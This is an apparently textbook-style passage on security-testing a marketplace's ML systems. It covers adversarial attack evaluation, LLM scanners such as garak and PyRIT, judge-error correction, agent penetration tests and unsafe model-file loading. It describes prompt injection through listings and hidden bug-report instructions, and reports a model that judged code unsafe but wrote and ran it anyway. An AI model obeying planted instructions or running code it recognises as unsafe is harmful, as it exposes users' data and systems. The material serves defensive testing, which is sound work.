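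Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published models without random components. It gave a lower robust accuracy than the original papers reported for all but one model, and the drop exceeded ten percentage points for 13. One model's robust accuracy fell from a reported 64.25% to zero. Another had 89.5% robust accuracy under PGD with the ordinary loss but 0% under the version with the DLR loss, so a team that ran only the ordinary version would have greatly overestimated the model's robustness.

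AutoAttack soon became a common test of robustness. By 2022, the RobustBench leaderboard was using it to rank more than 120 models (*Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles*, 2022). AutoAttack's inventors recommend it as a minimum test, and it doesn't adapt to unusual defences.

### Six ways for an attack to fail

A developer who gets a high robust accuracy needs to know whether the model is robust or the attack failed. *Indicators of Attack Failure* (Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues, 2021) presents automated checks for six known or newly found attack failures.

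| Failure | Indicator | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The gradient is missing or zero | *Unavailable gradients:* computing it gives an error or only zeros | Substitute a smooth approximation, as for shattered gradients |
| The gradient is mostly noise | *Unstable predictions:* at 100 random points very close to the input, the loss differs by at least 10% on average | Average over many random draws |
| The code throws away a success | *Silent success:* an earlier step fooled the model, but the final one didn't | Return the best result from the whole run |
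| The attack stops too early | *Incomplete optimization:* the last ten steps account for at least 1% of the total improvement in the loss | Use more steps or larger ones |
| The attack ignores the defence | *Transfer failure:* the altered input fools a stand-in model but not the real one | Build every part of the defence into the attack |
| The attack gets stuck | *Unconstrained attack failure:* it fails even with no limit on the change | Choose a different loss |

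To save time, the developer first tests the gradient and the stability of the loss on a few inputs (Pintor and colleagues used ten), since problems there would make a full run of the attack pointless. The next three indicators use the results of the full run. If none of them explains why the attack is still failing, the developer tries an attack without limits on the same few inputs. A program can apply some remedies automatically, but building a defence into an attack or finding a better loss takes expertise.

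Pintor and colleagues applied the procedure to seven published defences. One defence was an ensemble of networks, and its developers had measured 48% robust accuracy using only ten steps of PGD. With 100 steps, robust accuracy was zero. Another defence compressed photos as JPEGs, but its developers had tested it with photos altered to fool the model without compression. When the attack took the compression into account, robust accuracy fell from 74% to 1%. AutoAttack's two versions of PGD, which can't handle the compression directly, had left it at 51% and 70%.

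Silent success affected the PGD code in ART, Foolbox and two other popular libraries. Their maintainers may have fixed it since, but a developer can guard against it in any version by keeping the best altered input found so far at each step.

These results are weaker evidence about false alarms. Pintor and colleagues chose most of the defences because other researchers had already found their evaluations wrong. They included only two sound evaluations, neither of which set off an indicator. They then tested six well-known robust models, and the unlimited attack failed for at least two inputs out of ten on each. They call those evaluations unreliable but don't report a repaired attack on these models, so it is unclear whether robust accuracy within the usual limits would drop. An evaluation that sets off no indicator doesn't prove that a model is robust either, since a stronger attack may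 exist.

### The same attack in different libraries

Attacks with the same name can give very different results in different libraries. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) compared 102 implementations of 20 gradient attacks on nine image models. Each implementation could make at most 2,000 passes through the model per image, counting both predictions and gradient calculations.

For every model, they plotted robust accuracy against ε, the size of the permitted change. The curve starts at ordinary accuracy and falls as ε grows. They combined the best results of all the attacks into one reference curve. They then scored each attack by how much accuracy it removed across the whole range of ε, as a percentage of the accuracy removed by the combined best results. An attack that matched the best known result on every image would score 100%.

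On CIFAR-10 with the ℓ<sub>1</sub> distance, the original code for AutoAttack's self-adjusting PGD scored 90.9%, and ART's version scored 26%. Cinà and colleagues traced the gap to ART's default of starting the attack from five random points instead of one, which used up the permitted passes before the attack could search for smaller changes. The gap might be smaller without a cap on passes, because extra starting points don't weaken an attack that has enough passes to use them.

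The original code isn't always the best choice either. On ImageNet, a large collection of photos, the original scored 39.1% with the ℓ<sub>∞</sub> distance, while the version in another library, AdvLib, scored 97%. AdvLib used DLR by default and the original used the ordinary loss. Cinà and colleagues also found programming errors, one of them in Foolbox, that made some attacks crash, which a developer would at least notice.

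AutoAttack now displays warnings about randomness and zero gradients. RobustBench flags a result when Square Attack beats the gradient attacks, which is one of the signs that Athalye and colleagues listed. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) describes an online leaderboard of attack implementations, but still advises practitioners to audit the code before trusting it. The marketplace's team could do a simple audit by running two libraries' versions of an attack on the same 100 photos and investigating any large difference.

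### A test on 1,000 photos

Suppose a marketplace developer tests the filter on 1,000 photos, and it classifies 940 correctly. The developer lets the attack change each pixel value by up to 8 brightness steps, then runs PGD from the original photo for ten iterations of half a brightness step each. The attack makes the filter misclassify 282 of those 940 photos, leaving 658 correct, so robust accuracy is 65.8%.

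The team is pleased, but simple arithmetic already shows a problem. Ten steps of 0.5 can move a pixel value by at most 5, so the attack never reaches the limit of 8. Further checks also point to trouble:

| Check | Result for the ten-step attack | What a sound attack would show |
|---|---|---|
| One jump of the full 8 | Breaks 344 photos, against 282 | The one-step attack breaks fewer |
| Query-only attack on 100 of the photos | Breaks 42, against 30 | The query-only attack breaks no more |
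| Limit raised from 8 to 16 | Breaks the same 282 photos | More photos break |
| No limit, on ten photos | Seven survive | None survive |
| Loss over the last three steps, on ten photos | Still rising on seven | Level |
| Gradient at the start, on ten photos | Exactly zero on three | Not zero |
| Earlier successes | 38 photos were misclassified at some step but not at the last | The code returns these as successes |
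| Random noise on ten surviving photos | Finds no errors | Finds no errors |

The random-noise check missed the problem, so passing a single check would have been weak evidence that nothing was wrong. The loss check uses a window of three steps because the standard window of ten would cover the entire run and flag any photo where the attack made progress.

The developer makes three repairs. Saving the best result from each run raises the number of broken photos to 320 and lowers robust accuracy to 62.0%. Running 100 steps, each a full brightness step in size, raises the number to 611 and lowers accuracy to 32.9%. The filter's probabilities had rounded to 1 on the remaining photos with zero gradients, so the developer switches to a loss based on raw scores. The repaired attack breaks 903 photos and fails on 37, which leaves robust accuracy at 3.7%.

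A margin of error would not have shown that the test was bad. For 658 photos out of 1,000, the usual 95% interval runs from about 63% to 69%. That range accounts for chance in which photos were selected, but not for the possibility that the attack didn't work.

The attack success rate also depends on how it is defined. The ten-step attack made the filter misclassify 282 of the 940 photos it had originally classified correctly, a rate of 30.0%. Cinà and colleagues also count photos that were misclassified before the attack. Here there were 60, so their definition would give 342 of 1,000, or 34.2%. A team that compares its rate with a published one should check which definition the publication uses.

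### Deciding whether to release

A robust accuracy of 3.7% is normal for a classifier without a defence. With the same limit on CIFAR-10, Pintor and colleagues measured 0% for an ordinary model and 48% for an adversarially trained one. The developer now knows that someone with the filter's weights could defeat it on nearly any photo. Whether that should delay the release depends on several facts that robust accuracy does not measure.

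The 3.7% figure doesn't show which mistakes the attack caused. The test counted the attack as successful even when the filter mistook a chair for a weapon, which wouldn't help someone sell banned knives. If all 37 surviving photos show furniture, the filter mislabeled every weapon in the test, but if most of them show weapons, it is doing better than 3.7% suggests. The developer should rerun the attack on photos of banned goods and count only those that the filter would then allow. *Auto-ART* (2026), a review of robustness testing, lists eight assumptions that the research relies on without checking, including that average robustness approximates worst-case safety.

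Testing at a single limit also doesn't show how quickly the filter fails as the limit increases. A filter with 3.7% robust accuracy at eight brightness steps might have 80% at one step, or only 5%. Plotting robust accuracy against the limit would show which, and would help the team judge whether an attack could survive the compression that photos go through on upload.

The 3.7% applies to an attacker who knows the weights, but the marketplace keeps its weights private. To make a release decision, the team also needs results for the query-only attack at a realistic number of queries and for photos prepared on the public base model. If both attacks mostly fail, protecting the weights and limiting queries may be enough for now. The team would then have to re-evaluate the filter if the weights leaked.

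The team can't judge a defence by robust accuracy alone either. Adversarial training might raise it to 40% but also block another 2% of honest listings. If sellers post 10,000 photos of permitted goods a day, that would be 200 more blocked photos daily.

The result also goes out of date. *Auto-ART* ranks the assumption that a fixed set of attacks can represent safety as the most consequential of the eight, because new attacks routinely get past models that withstood the old ones. The marketplace has a more immediate reason to repeat its test, since it retrains the filter every month and the figure applies only to the version the developer attacked.

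The release also depends on the separate test with 100 partly hidden weapons, because adversarial training against small pixel changes might raise the 3.7% considerably, but the classifier might still miss knives with covered blades.

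## Testing applications built on language models

Suppose the marketplace adds an assistant, built on a rented language model, that reads listings and answers sellers' questions. The team would then put prompt injection back on its list of attacks, because strangers write the listings. When a seller asks how a price compares with similar items, the assistant fetches rival listings, and one of them may contain an instruction aimed at the assistant.

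The harm that sentence can do depends largely on the software around the model. An assistant that can only search public listings might give the seller bad advice. An assistant with more tools might act on the rival's instructions. The damage then depends on whose permissions the tools use.

| Tool | With an account that can reach everything | With only the asking seller's permissions |
|---|---|---|
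| Look up an order | Planted text could expose any buyer's address | It could expose only that seller's buyers |
| Edit a listing | It could change any listing on the site | It could still lower that seller's own prices |
| Send a message | It could write to anyone in the marketplace's name | It could write only to people the seller may contact |

Testing the model alone can make the application seem safer or less safe than it is. The model's supplier may have found that it resists most planted instructions, but the supplier didn't test it with the marketplace's tools or the code that pastes listings into its input. The model may also obey an instruction to edit someone else's listing when the edit tool would block the change. The team therefore has to attack a copy of the whole application by posting a listing, as an attacker would, and then check what changed in the database.

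### How a scanner attacks an application

Scanners for language models automate much of this work. Brokman, Hofman and colleagues found the same basic design in four of them (*Insights and Current Gaps in Open-Source LLM Vulnerability Scanners*, 2024). Each scanner has a source of attack prompts, a connection to the target, a judge that decides whether an attack succeeded, and a record of the results. The prompts can come from a fixed collection, or a second language model can write them during the test. The judge can be a rule that looks for certain words or another language model.

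Derczynski, Galinkin and colleagues (2024) present garak, a command-line scanner modelled on Nmap, a program that sends packets to a network and analyses the replies. Each of garak's probes sends prompts designed to expose one kind of weakness, such as prompt injection or the repetition of training data. Garak can connect to any program that takes text and returns text. Optional components reword or encode the prompts. Detectors then check the answers, using either keywords or trained classifiers. Derczynski and colleagues warn that keyword detectors recognise only known problems.

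A language model can answer the same prompt differently each time, so garak by default collects ten answers per prompt. It logs every attempt, logs apparently successful attacks separately, and produces a summary page that lists the weakest areas first. According to NVIDIA's *garak, LLM vulnerability scanner*, a result of 840/840 means the model gave 840 answers and all of them seemed acceptable, but a newcomer could easily mistake it for 840 successful attacks.

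PyRIT, from Microsoft's AI red team, gives developers components for building their own attacks. *PyRIT* (Lopez Munoz, Minnich and colleagues, 2024) describes separate parts for storing, transforming and sending prompts, scoring the answers and recording every exchange. Other components, called orchestrators, combine these into an attack. In a multi-turn attack, a language model writes a message, reads the target's reply and tries again until a scorer marks the goal as reached. In a demonstration, PyRIT extracted the passwords from the first four of ten levels of Gandalf, a chatbot for practising such attacks.

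A PyRIT target can be a chat window, or an email or web page that a model will read later. A marketplace developer could write a target that posts a listing on the test site and then, as an ordinary seller, asks the assistant a question that makes it read the listing.

Automation helps most with coverage and repetition. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025), from the same Microsoft team, notes that testing at scale lets testers estimate how likely a failure is, which they can't do from a single attempt. Someone who tried an attack five times by hand would probably miss it if it worked once in 50 attempts, but a persistent seller could post 50 listings.

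### Testing the tools as well as the answers

Scanners were originally built to judge text, but an agent, a language model that can take actions through tools, can do damage without writing anything suspicious. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Evaluating PyRIT for Agentic AI Red Teaming* (2026) concludes that PyRIT tests how a model behaves under attack but doesn't itself track or enforce an agent's permissions. For example, a prompt might tell the model that it has been promoted to administrator. If the model then claims to have opened a restricted database, the test has shown that the prompt fooled the model, but not that the model gained access to the database.

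garak has a newer probe, Agent Breaker, made for applications that use tools. An attacking model analyses each of the agent's tools for weaknesses, writes attacks aimed at them and checks for success by talking to the agent. But an agent may say it has changed a price when it hasn't, or change one without mentioning it.

The marketplace's developers can check whether an attack worked without relying on the agent's report. Before the test, they give an invented buyer a unique street name and record every listing's price. An attack on the order tool succeeds if the street name appears in an answer or message to someone who shouldn't have it. An attack on the edit tool succeeds if a price changes without the seller asking. A few lines of code can check the logs and the database for both outcomes, and will rarely be wrong. The developers need a language model as judge only for outcomes that require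 interpretation, such as whether the assistant gave a seller advice that a rival had planted.

### Four scanners, four very different rates

Brokman and colleagues ran garak, PyRIT, Giskard and Meta's CyberSecEval against four language models, using about 5,000 attack prompts. They also labelled more than a thousand answers by hand to check the scanners' judges. The table gives the results on OpenAI's GPT-4o for jailbreak prompts, which try to get a model past its restrictions.

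| Scanner | Jailbreak prompts | Reported success rate | Margin of error from the judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| garak | 802 | 55% | 16.8% |
| CyberSecEval | 251 | 48.6% | 14.3% |
| PyRIT | 310 | 9% | 8.9% |
| Giskard | 90 | 7.8% | 3.1% |

The model was the same in every row, so a success rate means little without the name of the scanner and its prompts. Each scanner's own judge counted the successes, so the 55% doesn't show that garak's attacks are six times as good as PyRIT's. Garak's judges had error rates of up to 37% in detecting successful attacks. In one of garak's other categories, on the model Command R, the margin of error (26.4%) was larger than the reported success rate (23%).

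Some of the mistakes were simple. One rule treated any answer containing the word "unethical" as a refusal, even one that expressed willingness to be unethical. Another rule missed a successful attack because the answer lacked a colon. The language-model judges made odder errors. One identified harmful content but passed the answer because it also contained a refusal. Another marked a plain refusal as a failure because the scanner had invented a requirement that the target offer a way to report problems.

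PyRIT's judges ranked as the most reliable, but this ranking is uncertain. Some published margins are as small as 0.01% while others exceed 15%, so a few may be fractions printed as percentages. Half of PyRIT's margins are among the very small ones.

The versions tested date from the second half of 2024, and both projects have changed a lot since then. NVIDIA listed garak 0.15.0 in June 2026. AppSec Santa reports that an earlier release, 0.14.1, added confidence intervals for success rates. Developers should check whether these intervals account for the judge's mistakes as well as chance.

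Rubinlake's *PyRIT Assess* reports that PyRIT reached version 1.0.0 in July 2026 and that this release added techniques from garak. Microsoft's *PyRIT* page has since listed version 1.2.1, which has a command-line scanner and a graphical interface. The page also describes ways to test complete applications through their web interfaces. The Cloud Security Alliance published its assessment a month before 1.0.0, so some of the gaps it found may have closed. Microsoft (2025) has also built PyRIT into its Foundry platform as a testing service that covers agents.

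Brokman and colleagues recommend garak to teams that want a broad, ready-made set of tests, and PyRIT to teams that will write their own. The marketplace could start with garak to look for common weaknesses, then use PyRIT to test attacks made through listings, since no general collection will contain prompts about the marketplace's edit tool.

### A judge that is usually right

Suppose the marketplace's developer makes 500 attempts to plant advice in the assistant's answers, and 10 succeed. A language-model judge correctly flags 90% of the successes and wrongly flags 5% of the failures. On average, it flags 9 of the 10 successes and 24.5 of the 490 failures. The scanner therefore reports about 33.5 successes, a rate of 6.7% when the true rate is 2%, and only about 27% of the flags are correct.

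The false alarms outnumber the real successes because far more attempts fail than succeed. They also make improvement hard to see. Even if the developer fixes the problem completely, the judge will still flag about 5% of the attempts, down only slightly from 6.7%.

With this judge, the scanner overstates the attack success rate when the true rate is below one third and understates it when the true rate is higher. At a true rate of 50%, it would report 47.5%.

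Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, correct for these errors with a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it by splitting the flags into two groups, the successes that the judge catches and the failures that it flags by mistake:

*p* = *q*<sub>1</sub>θ + (1 − *q*<sub>0</sub>)(1 − θ)

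- *p* is the share of attempts that the judge flags.
- θ (theta) is the true success rate.
- *q*<sub>1</sub> is the share of real successes that the judge flags, its sensitivity.
- *q*<sub>0</sub> is the share of real failures that the judge leaves unflagged, its specificity.

Solving for θ gives the correction:

θ = (*p* + *q*<sub>0</sub> − 1) / (*q*<sub>1</sub> + *q*<sub>0</sub> − 1)

For the marketplace, this gives (0.067 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.017 / 0.85 = 0.02, which matches the true rate of 2%.

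### How many answers to label by hand

In practice, nobody tells the developer that the judge catches 90% and wrongly flags 5%. The developer has to estimate both figures by labelling some answers by hand and comparing the labels with the judge's. Lee and colleagues give the variance of the corrected rate:

Var(θ) = [ *p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + (1 − θ)² *q*<sub>0</sub>(1 − *q*<sub>0</sub>)/*m*<sub>0</sub> + θ² *q*<sub>1</sub>(1 − *q*<sub>1</sub>)/*m*<sub>1</sub> ] / (*q*<sub>0</sub> + *q*<sub>1</sub> − 1)²

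Here *n* is the number of attempts the judge scored, *m*<sub>0</sub> is the number of hand-labelled failures and *m*<sub>1</sub> the number of hand-labelled successes. The usual 95% margin is 1.96 times the square root of the variance. With 20 labelled successes, the margins around the marketplace's 2% are roughly these:

| Attempts scored by the judge | Failures labelled by hand | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
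| 500 | 100 | ±5.6 percentage points |
| 500 | 500 | ±3.4 |
| 500 | 1,000 | ±3.0 |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | ±1.7 |
| 10,000 | 4,000 | ±1.0 |

A hundred labels are far too few to distinguish 2% from zero. Labelled failures matter far more than labelled successes here, because successes are rare and an error in *q*<sub>1</sub> hardly affects the result. Lee and colleagues suggest first labelling about ten answers of each kind, then using the results to decide how to divide the remaining labels.

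When successes are this rare, the developer would do better to read all 500 answers than to use the correction. Reading them all would find exactly 10 successes, and the measured success rate would have a margin of error of about 1.2 percentage points because the attempts themselves vary by chance. If 500 is too many, the developer can start with the 34 or so answers that the judge flagged and find nine of the successes. Checking a sample of the unflagged answers gives some idea of what the judge missed, but even if 100 of them contained no successes, the judge could still have missed about a dozen among the rest. The correction is more useful when attacks succeed often, or when there are far too many answers to read.

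The corrected figure can have a larger average error than the raw one, as work in epidemiology cited in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) shows. The risk grows as the judge gets closer to guessing, because the divisor, *q*<sub>0</sub> + *q*<sub>1</sub> − 1, shrinks towards zero. The formula also assumes that the judge's error rates are the same on the labelled answers as on the rest. A developer who labels only obvious successes will overestimate how many subtle ones the judge catches.

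A low defect rate reported by a weak judge doesn't show that an application has few defects. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examines a judge for agents that handle transactions, which caught only about a fifth of the known kinds of defect. If a judge with such low sensitivity flags one in ten answers, the true defect rate could be 29% to 56%. The paper presents this range as an illustration, because it measured sensitivity by kind of defect rather than by answer. When the judge flagged nothing, no correction could recover the true rate, and only human labels could help.

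Repeated attempts make a false alarm more likely. Many evaluations give an attack several tries at each goal and count it as successful if the judge flags any of them. If a judge wrongly flags 5% of failures, and its errors are independent, 20 failed tries have a 64% chance of producing at least one flag. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found a case where an attack that relies on many tries dropped from first to last in the ranking once the researchers corrected for false alarms. The paper recommends collecting several flagged answers for each goal instead of stopping at the first.

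*How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) compared language-model judges with a classifier trained for the task. The classifier flagged too many answers as successful attacks, while the language models missed successful attacks at an unstable rate. A polite refusal placed before harmful content could also mislead some of the language-model judges. The paper favours the classifier, although an attacker who has its weights can use gradients to fool it. It recommends that evaluators name their judge, report its precision and recall on hand-labelled answers, and test whether harmless-looking additions change its verdict. It also suggests multiplying the reported attack success rate by the judge's precision. For the marketplace, where precision is about 27%, this gives 1.8%, which is slightly too low because it leaves out the successful attack that the judge missed.

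### Two penetration tests of agent systems

A scanner sends attacks already programmed into it, while in a penetration test people try to break into a system with its owner's permission and follow up whatever they find. In *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems*, Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues (2026) describe two such tests that their team at IBM ran in 2025 on proprietary agent products. The team wanted to know whether companies' stricter coding standards and reviews had prevented the weaknesses known from open-source agents.

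One product was an assistant that fixed bugs in code stored on GitHub. When a developer tagged a bug report, agents read the report and a copy of the code, suggested a fix and, if the owner allowed it, wrote the new code. Anyone who could file a bug report could plant instructions in it and hide them from people viewing the page, while the model still read them. If the report contradicted the code, the assistant often relied on the report.

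The assistant could run only approved commands on its server, but some of them could start other programs. The testers used those commands to run code of their choice and open a connection to an outside machine. They could then reach storage that held copies of other repositories where the assistant was in use.

The second product let users build chatbots from ready-made tools, including one that ran Python code. When asked to write code that would open a connection to an outside machine, the model identified the code as potentially unsafe but wrote and ran it anyway. A debugging feature ran users' code without involving the model, so the model's refusals alone could not have protected the platform. The container, a packaged environment meant to separate the code from the rest of the system, could contact any outside address. It also held internal certificates, and it kept files between sessions,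 so one user might have found another's data.

In both systems, the agent's code ran with too many privileges and unrestricted outbound connections. The developers had relied on protections that made sense for other software. The GitHub assistant's team treated a tag as consent to anything the agent did, although the person applying the tag couldn't see hidden instructions. Developers had also relied on their existing cloud monitoring, which raised no alarm because the activity came from a trusted internal service.

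Eykholt and colleagues then reviewed the February 2026 code of OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant that can run commands on its user's computer. OpenClaw had many more defences, including lists of permitted users and tools and isolated containers for some tasks. But its main session ran outside a container by default, and its permission settings applied at several levels, with complicated rules about which took priority. A user could easily switch off a protection by mistake, and an automatic audit might not detect this because the settings would be valid.

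Because of these findings, they want researchers to supply ready-made protections that developers can add with a simple API call, such as sandboxes, which are closed environments that limit what code can read, change or contact. They argue that developers now often leave security to vague prompt instructions or to users who can't judge the risk, and that agents touch so many parts of a computer that few developers could secure every part. Their argument extends the case for safe defaults from single functions to the whole environment in which an agent runs.

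Two tests by one team can't show how common these weaknesses are, and the paper doesn't measure how well developers use a prebuilt sandbox. The sandbox would also need few settings, or it could have the same problem as OpenClaw. At the marketplace, it could stop the assistant from sending buyers' addresses to an unknown server, but it couldn't detect that a seller never asked for a lower price, so the edit tool has to check for that. Eykholt and colleagues therefore recommend that, in addition to sandboxes, developers use access rules based on the user and the task, checks on inputs and outputs, and detailed logs.

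### Containing the test

In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three outside organisations during misconfigured security tests, so a test environment needs its own check before anyone runs an attack in it. IBM's testers attacked the GitHub assistant in an isolated copy, away from live customers. The marketplace can do the same, and verify the isolation with a few harmless trials:

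- From inside the copy, a developer tries to contact an outside server that the team owns. The attempt should fail and appear in the log. Only the language model's supplier should be reachable.
- The developer tries the copy's passwords and API keys on the live site. None should work.
- The assistant sends a message to an invented buyer. It should arrive in a local test mailbox and nowhere else.
- Someone stops a run halfway through. The stop control and the spending limit should work from outside the copy, where the agent can't change them.

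The team should repeat these trials before each run, because one changed network setting can undo the isolation. The team must also keep planted listings off the live site, where other companies' agents might read them, and out of the photo filter's training data.

Careless isolation can make the test less realistic. If the developer removes the edit tool from the copy for safety, the test can't show whether a listing could cause the assistant to misuse that tool. The copy should keep the live assistant's tools and permission rules, but connect them to invented accounts and a separate database.

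## Checking models downloaded from others

The marketplace's base model could do harm in two ways. The file might contain code that runs on the training server as soon as someone loads it. Or the file might load normally, but its weights could contain a hidden backdoor that lets through any photo with a certain sticker. A tool that protects against one of these dangers usually doesn't protect against the other. Developers easily confuse the two, partly because "backdoor" can mean either. One interviewee, for example, thought only a malicious Python module could put a backdoor into a model.

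| Check | Code that runs on loading | Backdoor in the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Weights-only format | Leaves no place for code | No effect |
| Restricted loading | Blocks functions that nobody has approved | No effect |
| Model-file scanner | Flags suspicious functions | No effect |
| Loading in isolation | Limits the damage | No effect |
| Backdoor detection | No effect | Finds some |
| General antivirus program | Misses attacks written in pickle | No effect |
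| Accuracy on honest photos | No effect | No effect, since the photos lack the trigger |
| Publisher's signature | Shows who published the file, not whether it is safe | The same |

Antivirus programs, accuracy tests and signatures are useful for other reasons, but a team that relies on them alone has checked for neither danger.

### Why loading a file can run code

The instructions in a pickle file can import a function by name, give it arguments, call it and keep the result. In a harmless model, the function might turn stored numbers into an array of weights. In a malicious one, it might pass a command to the operating system. Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning* explains that the file can only name functions that already exist on the machine. This hardly limits an attacker, because Python has a built-in function that runs any Python code given to it as text.

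*DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) found pickle-based models in 9.3% of 10,023 popular Hugging Face repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026. Kellas and colleagues found them in 45% of popular repositories of any age. A team that chooses an older, well-known base model is therefore more likely to encounter pickle than 9.3% suggests.

### Weights-only formats and restricted loading

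A weights-only format such as safetensors stores a model's weights without executable code. Kellas and colleagues note that safetensors has passed independent security audits. The developer still needs code that defines the model's architecture, and if that code comes from a stranger's repository, it can be as dangerous as a pickle file. Publishers who convert a model to safetensors often leave the pickle version beside it, so the developer has to check which file the program loads.

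A restricted loader reads a pickle file but calls only functions on an approved list. PyTorch has worked this way by default since version 2.6. According to PyTorch's *torch.load* documentation, the default mode accepts only tensors (arrays of numbers), simple values, dictionaries and any types the user has approved.

Some harmless models need functions that the restricted mode blocks. Kellas and colleagues sampled 1,426 repositories that offered only pickle models, and 15.4% contained at least one model that the restricted mode would not load. Some libraries turn the restriction off so that their models work, and developers who use these libraries may not notice. PickleBall, a loader built by Kellas and colleagues, instead uses a library's source code to work out which functions its models should need. It loaded 79.8% of 252 harmless models and blocked all 84 malicious ones.

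A restricted loader has to process the dangerous file, so a bug in the loader can let an attack through. *SafePickle* (2026) treats this as a disadvantage compared with scanning, which doesn't run the file. Two entries in OSV, a public database of software flaws, describe such bugs in PyTorch's restricted mode. *GHSA-53q9-r3pm-6pq6* (2025) describes how a file could run code, and *PyTorch Vulnerable to Remote Code Execution via Untrusted Checkpoint Files* (2026) describes a memory flaw that could have the same result in versions before 2.10.0. PyTorch's documentation still warns developers never to load data from an untrusted source.

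### What the scanners look for

Hugging Face runs a malware scanner on every file each time someone changes a repository. Its pickle scanner lists what a file would import and highlights anything suspicious, without running the file. The site also shows scan results from outside companies. According to Hugging Face's *Third-party scanner*, JFrog analyses the code it finds in a model file because such code isn't always malicious. The file pages also include results from VirusTotal (VirusTotal, 2025).

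A function's name is often not enough to tell whether a file is malicious. Qin and colleagues ran PickleScan, which Hugging Face uses, on 697 harmless models, and it flagged 177 of them (25.4%). They also read the instructions in 21 files that Hugging Face had labelled unsafe and found nothing malicious. Most of these files belonged to image-recognition models that need a particular Python function to be rebuilt, and an attacker could use the same function.

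Qin and colleagues' scanner, DITTO, traces how a file would use each suspicious function. A language model then judges whether that use is a normal part of rebuilding a model. In the team's test, DITTO caught all 92 malicious models and wrongly flagged 0.7% of the 959 harmless ones. Because the same team built the scanner and the test set, DITTO may do worse on attacks the team didn't think of.

Malicious files are also much rarer in practice than in this test. If one file in a thousand were malicious, DITTO would raise about seven false alarms for every malicious file it caught, and PickleScan would raise about 250. After that many false alarms, a developer would probably dismiss a correct warning too.

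Developers can also misread a missing result. Hugging Face's *Malware Scanning* explains that a file without a badge may still be waiting for its scan, or the scan may have failed.

### When "safe" settings fail

*On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues, 2025) compared five popular machine-learning frameworks (Keras, TensorFlow, PyTorch, scikit-learn and XGBoost) and five sharing sites. Each framework documented at least one way of saving models that allows arbitrary code to run when the model is loaded. Among the sites, only Hugging Face documented any scanning of models. PyTorch Hub downloads code from other people's repositories and runs it.

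Digregorio and colleagues then examined two tools advertised as safe ways to load a complete model: Keras's safe mode and Skops, a library for saving scikit-learn models. Both describe the model in JSON, a text format for data. The loader turns these descriptions into Python objects, so an attacker can exploit gaps in its checks even though JSON can't run code by itself. They found six previously unknown flaws, three in each tool, that let a model file run arbitrary code. In one case, Keras silently ignored the safe-mode setting when it loaded an older file format.

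The maintainers fixed the flaws, but the fixes only protect people who update, and Keras versions from 2023 still had more downloads than most newer versions. Google's security team told the researchers that it did not consider safe mode reliable enough to be a security boundary, because "models are code".

Several weeks after the flaws became public, the researchers uploaded a demonstration of each one to Hugging Face, with its permission. The site labelled three files unsafe and two safe, and one scan never finished. None of the scanners supported the format of the two "safe" files, so the label meant only that no scanner had reported a problem. The site also labelled two harmless files unsafe because they contained a type of layer that can carry code.

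### How comfortable developers feel

Digregorio and colleagues also surveyed people about loading shared models, without telling them the study was about security. They recruited participants through social media and direct contact. Sixty-two people completed the survey, and the analysis covers the 53 who had loaded or shared models before. Of these, 33 worked mainly in machine learning or AI and nine in cybersecurity. Participants rated their comfort with four loading scripts from 1 to 10 and explained any discomfort.

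| Script | Average comfort | Worried about code execution |
|---|---|---|
| Keras, safe mode off | 4.5 | 44 of 53 |
| Keras, safe mode on | 7.8 | 8 of 53 |
| PyTorch, restricted mode off | 5.9 | 28 of 53 |
| PyTorch, restricted mode on | 7.0 | 13 of 53 |

Participants were partly right to feel safer, since both settings block known attacks. But only four of the 44 participants from outside cybersecurity still worried about code execution with Keras's safe mode on, even though the researchers had found three ways to run code in that mode.

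The names of the settings may have influenced participants. With the protection off, both frameworks can run any code in the file, yet far fewer participants worried about PyTorch, where the setting is called "weights_only" rather than "safe_mode". The survey also mentioned another difference, that PyTorch's restricted mode requires the user to get the model's code separately, which may have kept participants from feeling even more comfortable.

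Scanning also seemed to reassure people. Of the 53 participants, 39 (74%) said they would feel more comfortable loading a model from a site such as Hugging Face, which has built-in scanners. The site's reputation may explain part of this. Scanners catch some known attacks, so a little more comfort is reasonable, but that comfort can be misplaced, as with the two exploits labelled "safe". The survey measured only how people felt about short scripts, and they may take more or less care at work.

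### Problems that developers report

Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026), in *Securing the AI Supply Chain*, studied the problems developers bring up. They collected about 2.2 million discussions from Hugging Face and from linked projects on the code-sharing site GitHub. They used keywords and a trained classifier to pick out 312,868 that appeared to concern security, then read a sample of 753 and sorted the contents into 32 kinds of issue and 24 kinds of solution, under four themes.

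| Theme | Typical issues | Times an issue came up | Times a solution came up |
|---|---|---|---|
| System and software | Crashes, unsafe file loading, bad default settings | 945 | 369 |
| External tools and ecosystem | Outdated or malicious packages, excessive permissions | 339 | 289 |
| Model | Prompt injection, harmful output | 164 | 33 |
| Data | Leaked or contaminated data | 77 | 6 |

These counts don't show what share of issues developers fixed, because a solution under one theme often addressed an issue under another, and the researchers counted suggestions as well as finished fixes. Even so, developers had far fewer solutions for models and data than for ordinary software.

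Nguyen and colleagues define security broadly, and their largest group of issues is crashes and other failures caused by incompatible software. Unsafe file loading came up 85 times, and developers suggested practical fixes such as switching to safetensors or requiring explicit permission to load pickle. No category under "Model" covers backdoors in downloaded weights. Such backdoors may be rare, or the people who downloaded the weights may not have noticed them.

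Nguyen and colleagues also describe how attackers compromised Ultralytics, a widely used machine-learning package, and made it install software that secretly mines cryptocurrency. No check of a model file would have caught this attack, so the marketplace has to check the library that loads its model as well as the model itself.

### What backdoor detection can offer

Detection methods look for signs of a backdoor in a model's weights, outputs or inputs. They all depend on conditions that a small team may not be able to meet.

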